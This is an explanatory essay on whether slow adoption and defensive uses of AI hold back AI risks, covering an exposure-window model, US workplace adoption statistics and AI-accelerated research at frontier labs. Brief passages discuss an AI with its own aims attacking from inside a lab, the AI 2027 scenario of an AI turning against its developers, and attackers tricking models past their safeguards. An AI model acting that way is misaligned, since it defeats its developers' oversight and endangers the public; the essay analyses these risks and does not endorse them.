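# Will slow adoption and defensive uses of AI hold back AI-driven risks?

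## The question and the delays that decide it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. The people who improve AI work largely at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. They choose research ideas, write code and run experiments, with growing help from AI. If AI did nearly all of this work, each better system would speed up the development of the next. As a simple illustration, suppose one generation took a year to build and each later generation took half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Real progress could not keep accelerating like this for long, because experiments need chips and electricity, and some knowledge can only come from outside the lab. But even a short run of such speed-ups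 might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

Experts disagree about whether this will happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Two groups of forecasters set out their differences together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One group expects very fast gains once AI automates AI research, while the other expects bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold the gains back.

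A separate dispute starts from the assumption that capability does rise very fast, and concerns whether harm would rise equally fast.

### Two claims and two replies

People who expect harm from AI to come later or be milder rely on two claims. The first is that friction delays harm. Friction here means anything that slows the adoption of a technology, such as habit, purchasing rules, regulation and retraining. The second claim is that defensive uses of AI reduce harm.

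The friction claim owes much to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish several stages that people often blur when they talk about "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a decision by a person, firm or agency to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society, including the changes in organisation, habit and law that it needs. An actor's adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and that actor using it effectively.

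Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so fast invention need not mean fast impact. They intend this argument to hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They also expect organisations to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, which would expose a badly behaved system while the stakes were still low. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

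The defence claim depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend or do to offset a given effort by an attacker. A software company can use AI to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in its own code and fix them before anyone else notices. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, and expect similar gains in screening for dangerous genetic sequences.

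*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) gives further reasons for optimism about computer security. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the systems under attack. They also have a strong motive to adopt AI because they are already losing. Skilled, well-funded attackers have less to gain from AI because they can break into any organisation by older methods. This last point is weaker for unskilled attackers, since AI might give them the skill they lack.

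The two claims need separate testing, and Kapoor and Narayanan now separate them too. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that their argument from slow diffusion concerns the labour market. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offence-defence balance, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. This is a large concession, because it leaves defence as nearly the only protection against deliberate misuse.

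Critics of the friction claim reply that the dangerous actors adopt AI quickly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 takeover scenario, makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its example is medicine. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis needs meetings, a contract, IT specialists and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The hospital's purchasing records would show almost none of this use. The study is weaker evidence about adoption lags, because doctors can use a tool without using it effectively. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are the AI labs, the government and the military.

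Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the same reply based on competition. Nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore rules as Uber ignored taxi laws might adopt AI early and outcompete more careful rivals.

The reply to the defence claim is that friction delays defenders too. A hospital that takes years to approve a new diagnostic tool may also take years to replace its insecure computers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended and at real risk. More friction therefore strengthens the claim that slow adoption will hold back AI-driven risks, but weakens the claim that defensive uses will. Both camps in the Asterisk essay accept that wider use of AI may help defenders learn to resist cyberattacks and other AI-enabled threats, so slow diffusion could increase some risks as well as reduce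 others.

### The average adopter and the fastest one

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one measure of adoption for two kinds of harm.

Some harms grow with total use. If each firm that adopts an AI system cuts five jobs, a thousand firms cut 5,000 and two thousand cut 10,000. Halving the rate of adoption halves the jobs lost each year and gives workers more time to find other work. For these harms, average adoption is the right number to watch, although it can hide large differences between countries. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

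Other harms need only one actor. A single group could release a dangerous virus or shut down a power grid, and a single lab could start an intelligence explosion. How soon these harms could happen depends on the shortest adoption lag among the actors able and willing to cause them. That lag can be very short even when the average is long. If 20 groups each have an average adoption lag of 60 months, and each has the same small chance of adopting in any month, independently of the others, then the expected lag of the fastest group is 60 ÷ 20, or 3 months. With 60 such groups it would be one month, while the average for all groups would still be 60 months. Real groups copy one another and differ in skill, so the exact figures mean little, but statistics on typical firms are not enough to predict how soon the first attack will come.

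The slowest adopter among defenders may matter most, because attackers can choose their targets and will pick a hospital that hasn't upgraded its defenses over one that has.

### A model of the exposure window

A simple model, which is this reference's own illustration, puts these delays together. Defenders get a new capability at time 0. Attackers get it after a head start, H, the time during which defenders have the capability and attackers do not. The attackers then need a further time, A, to learn to use it. Defenders need a time D, counted from time 0, to put protection in place. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use the capability and the defences against it are not yet in place:

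exposure window = D − (H + A), or zero if that is negative.

If H = 3 months, A = 1 month and D = 12 months, attackers are ready at month 4 and defenders at month 12, so the window lasts 8 months. A is a single actor's adoption lag, while D is closer to diffusion because it runs until many separate organisations have changed what they do. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that D is much larger than A.

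| Change (all times in months) | H | A | D | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Head start twice as long | 6 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Deployment twice as fast | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Both of these | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Twice the friction for both sides | 3 | 2 | 24 | 19 |
| Faster AI progress halves H and A only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Faster AI progress halves H, A and D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |

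The friction row is a problem for the optimists. Doubling friction delays the first possible attack from month 4 to month 5, but it adds a year to the defenders' work, so the window grows from 8 months to 19. If friction added the same number of months to A and to D, the window would start later but stay the same length. Friction shortens the window only when it delays attackers by more months than defenders.

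Faster AI progress can help or hurt, depending on whether it shortens D. If designing a defence takes 2 of the 12 months and installing it takes 10, AI that made the design work instant would cut D only to 10 months. Faster progress also means new capabilities arrive more often. If each one brings an 8-month window of exposure, defenders get 4 months a year without exposure when a new capability arrives every 12 months, but none when one arrives every 6 months, because the windows overlap.

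The lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier is a rough measure of whether a 3-month head start is realistic, since anyone can download and run open-weight models and strip out their safeguards, and nobody can recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI had earlier put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

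The lag in hacking ability looks somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at 6 to 7 months in *The Epoch Brief*. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an open model released in October matched a closed one from June, and judged that the gap it had measured earlier had broadly held. With A and D unchanged, a 4-month head start leaves a window of 7 months, and a 7-month head start leaves a window of 4 months.

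These figures are only a proxy for H. An attacker who steals a closed model, or tricks one into ignoring its safeguards, doesn't have to wait for an open copy. The head start is also little help to a defender who can't use the closed model.

The published idea closest to this model is the "adaptation buffer" in Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner starts from the premise that the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly once somebody has reached it, so attempts to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for good would become steadily more invasive and less effective. The gap before the capability spreads is still useful, because defenders know in that period what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests lengthening this buffer by delaying the wide release of new capabilities and by forecasting dangerous ones earlier.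 Delaying release raises H. Earlier forecasts let defenders begin before time 0, and in the starting case six months of early work would leave D at 6 and the window at 2.

### Where the model fails

The model measures time, but harm is not proportional to time. A society can absorb a month of extra credit-card fraud, but one engineered pandemic may be irreversible. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2% in each exposed month, the risk would be about 15% over an 8-month window and about 4% over a 2-month window. Shortening the window would then clearly be very valuable, but whether a 4% risk is tolerable depends on what the attack would do, which the model does not include.

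It also treats protection as complete from month D, but real defences are partial. Ninety per cent of hospitals may be secure by month 12 and the rest never, in which case the window never closes for the rest. Treating protection this way can also overstate the risk. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability, and its framework includes measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. Good backups, for example, do not shorten the window for an attack on a hospital's computers, but they make the attack much less damaging.

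The model fails worst when the AI itself is the attacker, because it depends on defenders having the capability first and on that capability working for them. A frontier AI with aims of its own would have the capability at time 0, inside the lab, so H would be zero and A might be close to zero. With D at 12 months, the window would be about a year, and defenders who used the same AI for protection would be relying on their attacker. Toner explicitly excludes AI takeover from the buffer argument, reasoning that humanity has long experience with powerful tools in bad hands but none with machines more capable than itself.

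### What the eight cases test

Adoption in American workplaces shows how quickly AI spreads on average, which matters for harms like job loss. AI companies are at the opposite extreme because their few expert users have every reason to adopt new models immediately, and an intelligence explosion would begin there. Rules that make a lab wait before using a new model in its own research would slow this adoption, but we still need to find out whether the wait would be long enough to matter.

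Two cases concern software. Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a powerful model before its general release, tests how much a head start helps. The flood of patches in 2026 tests D, because a patch, the change that fixes a vulnerability, protects nobody until someone installs it. Pandemic defence raises the same problem, because factories have to make vaccines and air filters and people have to use them. Governments and armed forces test whether large bureaucracies with access to unusual powers adopt AI slowly, as the friction claim would suggest, or fast. The AI 2027 scenario removes the head start and tests whether defences already in place could stop an AI that had turned against its developers.

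## AI in American workplaces, compared with factory electrification

Slow adoption is most likely to hold AI back in ordinary workplaces, where a new tool has to fit in with budgets, contracts, colleagues and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on such workplaces in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. This prediction can be checked well in American workplaces because several national surveys now track who uses AI there, how often, and for how much of the working week.

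### Speed limits from the laboratory to the office

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage between a new AI method and its economic effects has its own speed limit, so removing one limit leaves the others in place.

Methods can improve very fast when a computer can generate its own practice. According to Second Thoughts, the game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which driving produces data, the data improve the software, and the improved software can drive in harder conditions, but that loop took more than two decades. A mistake on the road, unlike one in a practice game, can kill someone, so companies could make each round of trials only a little more ambitious than the last. Some faults also appear only in real use. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, once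 gathered in a car park meant for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the long loop reflects how much data AI has needed so far, and that better AI may need less. This is a fair point about learning, but faster learning doesn't help much with proving that a car is safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so nobody can show from a few thousand miles of practice that a car is safer than they are.

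Turning a method into a useful product takes further work. The general AI models that choose posts for social media feeds can still need about a million lines of ordinary code around them. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which customer expects a phone call before the invoice arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect each industry, and sometimes each company, to go through its own trial and error. Privacy concerns make it harder for companies to share what they learn. Writing the code is now less of an obstacle. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, notes that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

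The limits on adoption are tightest where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical formulas that are decades old. One exception was a tool from the health-records company Epic, which used more complex methods to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. This input helped give the answer away in old patient records, but it isn't available when a hospital needs an early warning, before a doctor has suspected an infection and started treatment.

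### Why electric factories took 40 years

Even a safe, finished product may achieve little until the organisation using it changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is factory electrification, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years afterwards.

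A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts from the shaft drove the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many owners switched to electricity by replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor and keeping the shaft, the belts and the building, which saved them little.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines as a production line, in the order the product moved through them. This required different buildings and new methods of controlling the work. Workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained them. Factories in many industries had to work out these changes by experiment.

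The equivalent for AI would be a company that gives every employee a chatbot and leaves its approvals, meetings and forms as they were. The comparison is imperfect because an electric factory needed new machinery and often a new building, so an owner had good reason to wait until the old plant wore out. A company can rent AI by the month and gets the newest version as soon as the developer releases it. This removes one cause of the 40-year delay, but companies still have to reorganise their work. In a later guide on their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

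It is also too early to tell from the history of electrification how long the lag will be for AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, four years ago. In 1886, four years after Edison's station opened, a 10-year lag and a 40-year lag would have looked much the same.

### How many Americans use AI at work, and how much

Counts of businesses give the lowest figures for AI use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) gives a Census figure of a quarter by December. Older Census figures are lower partly because the bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". The question has covered all business functions since November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

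*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. The share of firms is lower because it counts small and large firms equally.

Surveys of workers give still higher figures, and they can separate casual users from heavy ones. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the polling company Gallup, has results for August 2026, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* has the same measures for a year earlier. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* tracks hours as well as users, using data from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

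| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% (Aug 2025) | 53% (Aug 2026) | Gallup |
| At least a few times a week | 23% (Aug 2025) | 32% (Aug 2026) | Gallup |
| Daily | 10% (Aug 2025) | 16% (Aug 2026) | Gallup |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) | FRED Blog |
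| Share of all work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) | FRED Blog |
| Share of all work hours that AI saved | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (Q2 2026) | FRED Blog |

More than half of employees use AI at work, but it helps with only 6.3% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor were right to insist on measuring hours, which are the better guide to economic effects. They relied on an early estimate that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours in August 2024. The newer series starts above that range in about the same months, so the method has presumably changed. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the series now uses the midpoint between the fewest and the most hours that fit each worker's answers. Comparing the old range with the current figure would therefore exaggerate the growth. Within the newer series, the share of hours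 rose by about half in seven quarters.

Whether that is slow depends on how the share grows from here. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, AI will assist half of all work hours in about 35 years, close to the electrification timetable. If it keeps rising by the same proportion, about 28% a year, it will get there in a little over eight. The series is too short to show which is closer to the truth. It also leaves out some AI use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that surveys of individuals miss AI that companies build into their own systems, and an AI agent that works overnight adds nothing to anyone's reported hours.

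The averages include a small group of very heavy users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found in a summer survey of 38,375 adults that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

Companies have found it harder than their employees to get results from AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, as ITPro reported, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of organisations saw any positive effect on operating profit. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had put that share at 39% the year before, so it barely changed even though the models got much better. In Gallup's figures for May 2026, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI said that it helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it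 had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how they collaborate. This looks much like the early stage of factory electrification, when factories installed electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

National productivity statistics can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter was at the low end of its range for the past two years. If workers had turned every hour AI saved them into extra output, the rise in hours saved from 1.6% to 2.2% would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Ordinary economic fluctuations are larger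 than that, so the official figure is consistent with either modest gains from AI or none.

### Workers who did not wait for their employers

The AI Futures Project thinks the evidence from hospitals and courts comes from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It calls the sepsis tool a relic of the 2010s, when employees could not yet use a general-purpose language model without asking permission. Besides the doctors already mentioned, the group cites a study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. It also doubts that the hours people spend using a technology are a good measure of its importance, since the average person spends only minutes a week on Amazon.

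Two of the figures above support the claim that workers have adopted AI without going through their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs at about 41% in November 2025. Firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers at around that time. If both numbers are right, at least 9 in every 100 workers, or more than a fifth of those using AI, were using it at firms that didn't report any. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, and the person who fills in a company's Census form may not know what colleagues are doing, though management's not knowing is part of what the AI Futures Project describes.

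Its figures for particular professions are less consistently supported. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, provide a check on them. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which of those they used AI for.

In computing, adoption is as high as the AI Futures Project suggests, with 85% of information security analysts and 87% of computer research scientists using AI at work. In law it is high but well short of 79%, as about half of the people who research laws and precedents used AI to do so. In medicine it is low. Only 5% of the workers who prescribe treatments used AI for that task, and 4% of those who evaluate patients' conditions used it for that. These workers include nurses and others as well as doctors, so the figures don't contradict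 the finding that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions at least once, but they do suggest that doctors rarely rely on it for the decision itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from an American Medical Association survey. Most doctors surveyed used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes, and only about 12% asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

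Some results for small occupations look odd. For example, 61% of construction equipment operators in the survey use AI. The comparison also includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, but the broad contrast between computing and medicine is probably reliable.

Adoption by individuals weakens one protection that Narayanan and Kapoor count on, the habit of trying AI on minor tasks first. An employee who uses AI privately may start with an important task. For example, lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that AI had invented, and they didn't need a law firm to approve a purchase before using it.

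The most aggressive adopters would set the pace for everyone if they were taking business from slower rivals, who would then have to copy them or shrink. The McKinsey surveys show little sign of this so far. If early adopters were pulling ahead, more companies should be reporting higher profits from AI, but the share has not grown. Small, nimble firms don't seem to be leading either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. However, most of these smaller organisations are not start-ups, and AI companies, which the AI Futures Project cares about most, are a tiny part of any such survey.

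In the results by occupation, the people who protect computer networks are among the keenest users of AI. The organisations they protect are slower to adopt it. Based on what AI can do, the researchers' model predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and 52% of bank tellers would use it, but only 17% and 18% did. Compliance rules and confidential data are likely reasons.

### Slow adoption, or models that are not good enough?

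A simpler explanation for slow uptake is that AI can't yet do most of the work. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, defends this view in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), calling diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that if AI workers were as good as people, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. Companies hire constantly, even though hiring is slow and a bad choice is expensive. An AI worker could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and the company could make unlimited copies of one that had proved itself.

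If friction is delaying AI adoption, some of that delay should persist when AI becomes much more powerful. But if adoption is slow because AI isn't yet capable enough, the delay will vanish at that point, and we can infer very little from today's slow uptake about how much time society would have.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed with Patel in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview in February 2026. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". He gave the example of Claude Code, which a developer at a large company could start using as easily as one at a start-up, yet large companies adopt it many months later. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, executives have to justify the spending, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Both kinds of company get the same model, so its abilities can't explain the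 delay. Amodei sells the product, but a seller has no obvious motive to exaggerate how long customers take to adopt it. His evidence supports a lag of months, not decades. He also conceded part of Patel's case, saying that AI's unreliable use of ordinary computer programs was blocking some deployment.

ChatGPT is another case in which uptake differed although the capability was the same. OpenAI offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but almost a year after their release fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began to pick the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this in their guide as an example of product design increasing use when better models had not. Some users may have had no question that needed a thinking model, but if that fully explained the low use, changing the menu would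 not have had such an effect.

For whole jobs, the evidence supported Patel's view at least until recently. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

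An invented example shows why a company might have had good reason to ignore these agents. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project, while trying AI first costs $5 and checking its result costs $20. If the AI fails, the company must also pay the freelancer. The company would then spend an average of $122.50 per project at a 2.5% success rate, $104 at 21%, and about $84 at 41.3%. Trying AI first saves money only if the success rate is above 25%, so at these prices it became worthwhile only with the newest model, and a company that waited until then was not slow to adopt. Patel's view implies that AI should take over much of this kind of work within months. If it takes years, friction is the better explanation for slow adoption.

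Freelance projects come with a written brief, which makes them easier for AI than most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on work closer to ordinary employment, using tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. One research group's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but a manager who had seen these results would be right not to hand over a job to AI.

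For single tasks, friction looks more important. Bick and colleagues use a simple rule for when a worker will use AI:

gain from using AI on the task ≥ obstacles that come with the task + the worker's own cost of using AI + other factors.

Patel's explanation concerns the gain from using AI, which is the left side of the rule. The researchers' framework treats this gain as the same for everyone who does a given task, so differences between those people have to come from the right side, which is where friction enters. These differences are large. Some people use AI for nearly everything, while others in the same job hardly use it. The task accounts for about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what. Adding the identity of the worker raises this to 44%, while adding only age, sex, race and education raises it to 13%. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) also reports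 that under 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

Experience seems to be part of the reason. Among people who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. The average worker had 4.7 tasks in all. Early users may simply be more enthusiastic, but Bick and colleagues also found signs of learning in two other tests. The method is limited because two accountants who both "prepare reports" may do quite different work, and AI may help only one of them. And if nobody uses AI for a task because AI can't do it, the method can't show that this is the reason.

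The time savings are harder to reconcile with Patel's view. Workers saved about 23 minutes per AI-assisted hour in late 2024 and about 21 minutes in spring 2026, based on dividing hours saved by hours assisted in the FRED figures. Models improved greatly over that period. Newer users may be less skilled or may use AI for less suitable tasks, which could hide an improvement among everyone else. Still, if weak models had been the main obstacle, the time saved per assisted hour would probably have risen.

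Narayanan, Kapoor and Patel agree that today's AI lacks a firm's tacit knowledge, but they classify the problem differently and disagree about what happens next. Narayanan and Kapoor treat tacit knowledge as a barrier to diffusion. Patel thinks AI is missing a capability, because it can't pick up such knowledge on the job as a new employee does over several months, and expects human-level learning of this kind to take another 5 to 10 years. If AI gains this ability, the barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would shrink without any company reorganising itself. The legal approvals and security reviews in Amodei's example would remain, since they don't depend on how well the AI understands the business.

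Better data could settle more of this. Researchers could track the use of a capability that has stopped improving, such as the transcription of dictated notes. If its use keeps rising for years, better models can't be the cause. They could also record how long each new model takes to reach effective use in different kinds of organisation, and publish the fastest and slowest cases along with the average.

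A randomised trial would be the most informative. Researchers could give one group of teams the newest model, give a second group the model plus training and permission to reorganise their work, and leave a third group unchanged. If the model alone raised output, the only problem at most other firms would be that they were slow to buy it. If only the reorganised teams improved, the history of the electric factory would be a good guide. If neither group with the model improved, the models would not be good enough for that work. The researchers would have to measure output directly, because people misjudge their own gains. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI, while the amount of their work that projects accepted fell by 20%.

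## AI research inside AI companies

An intelligence explosion depends on whether a few AI companies use their own AI well in research, not on whether hospitals, banks or law firms adopt it. The AI Futures Project makes this point in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Frontier labs face little regulation, their staff are unusually skilled at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using the latest model quickly.

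The labs adopt AI quickly. It is harder to measure how much this speeds up their research, and even harder to tell whether those gains could keep leading to further gains.

### How soon labs use new models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generates half of the company's new code.

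Staff at a lab can also use a model before the public hears much about it. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much Claude Mythos Preview helped them. The company published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, in April. The researchers were therefore using the model before its system card was published, while the large companies in Amodei's example take many months after a release to adopt a model. A lab can choose to make its own researchers wait, but they don't have to go through a slow purchasing process by default.

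Still, "at once" is a slight exaggeration. Anthropic took about 15 months to get from the preview of Claude Code to 80%, although the models also improved a lot in that time. OpenAI seems to have started slowly and then moved very fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start. That could still have meant heavy use, because running a coding agent can take far less computing power than training a model. But such a steep rise suggests that OpenAI had been using coding agents far less than it later found worthwhile. Even so, a lag of about a year is short compared with the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for the economy.

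### Trials and surveys of programmers

More code does not necessarily mean faster research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the gain directly in 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the trial's summary. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These were the tools of early 2025, so the result has little bearing on today's.

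METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people who benefited most from AI were avoiding the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some from joining. The trial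 is therefore weak evidence about productivity, but it does show how reluctant programmers had become to work without AI by the end of 2025.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's guesses. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, which is different from how much time it saved them. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes that would have taken days by hand, but the chart adds little value if the researcher wouldn't otherwise have built it. Cunningham and colleagues put the self-reported gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

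The 130 Anthropic researchers gave a much higher median estimate, about four times as much output as they would have had without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report to be of little use as evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

### How much faster the models improve

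How fast a lab's models improve is a better measure, because it counts only work that improved them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

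Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

There are good reasons to treat these numbers as rough. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The tests mostly have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the company's own estimate was similar. In an August report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet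 by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it.

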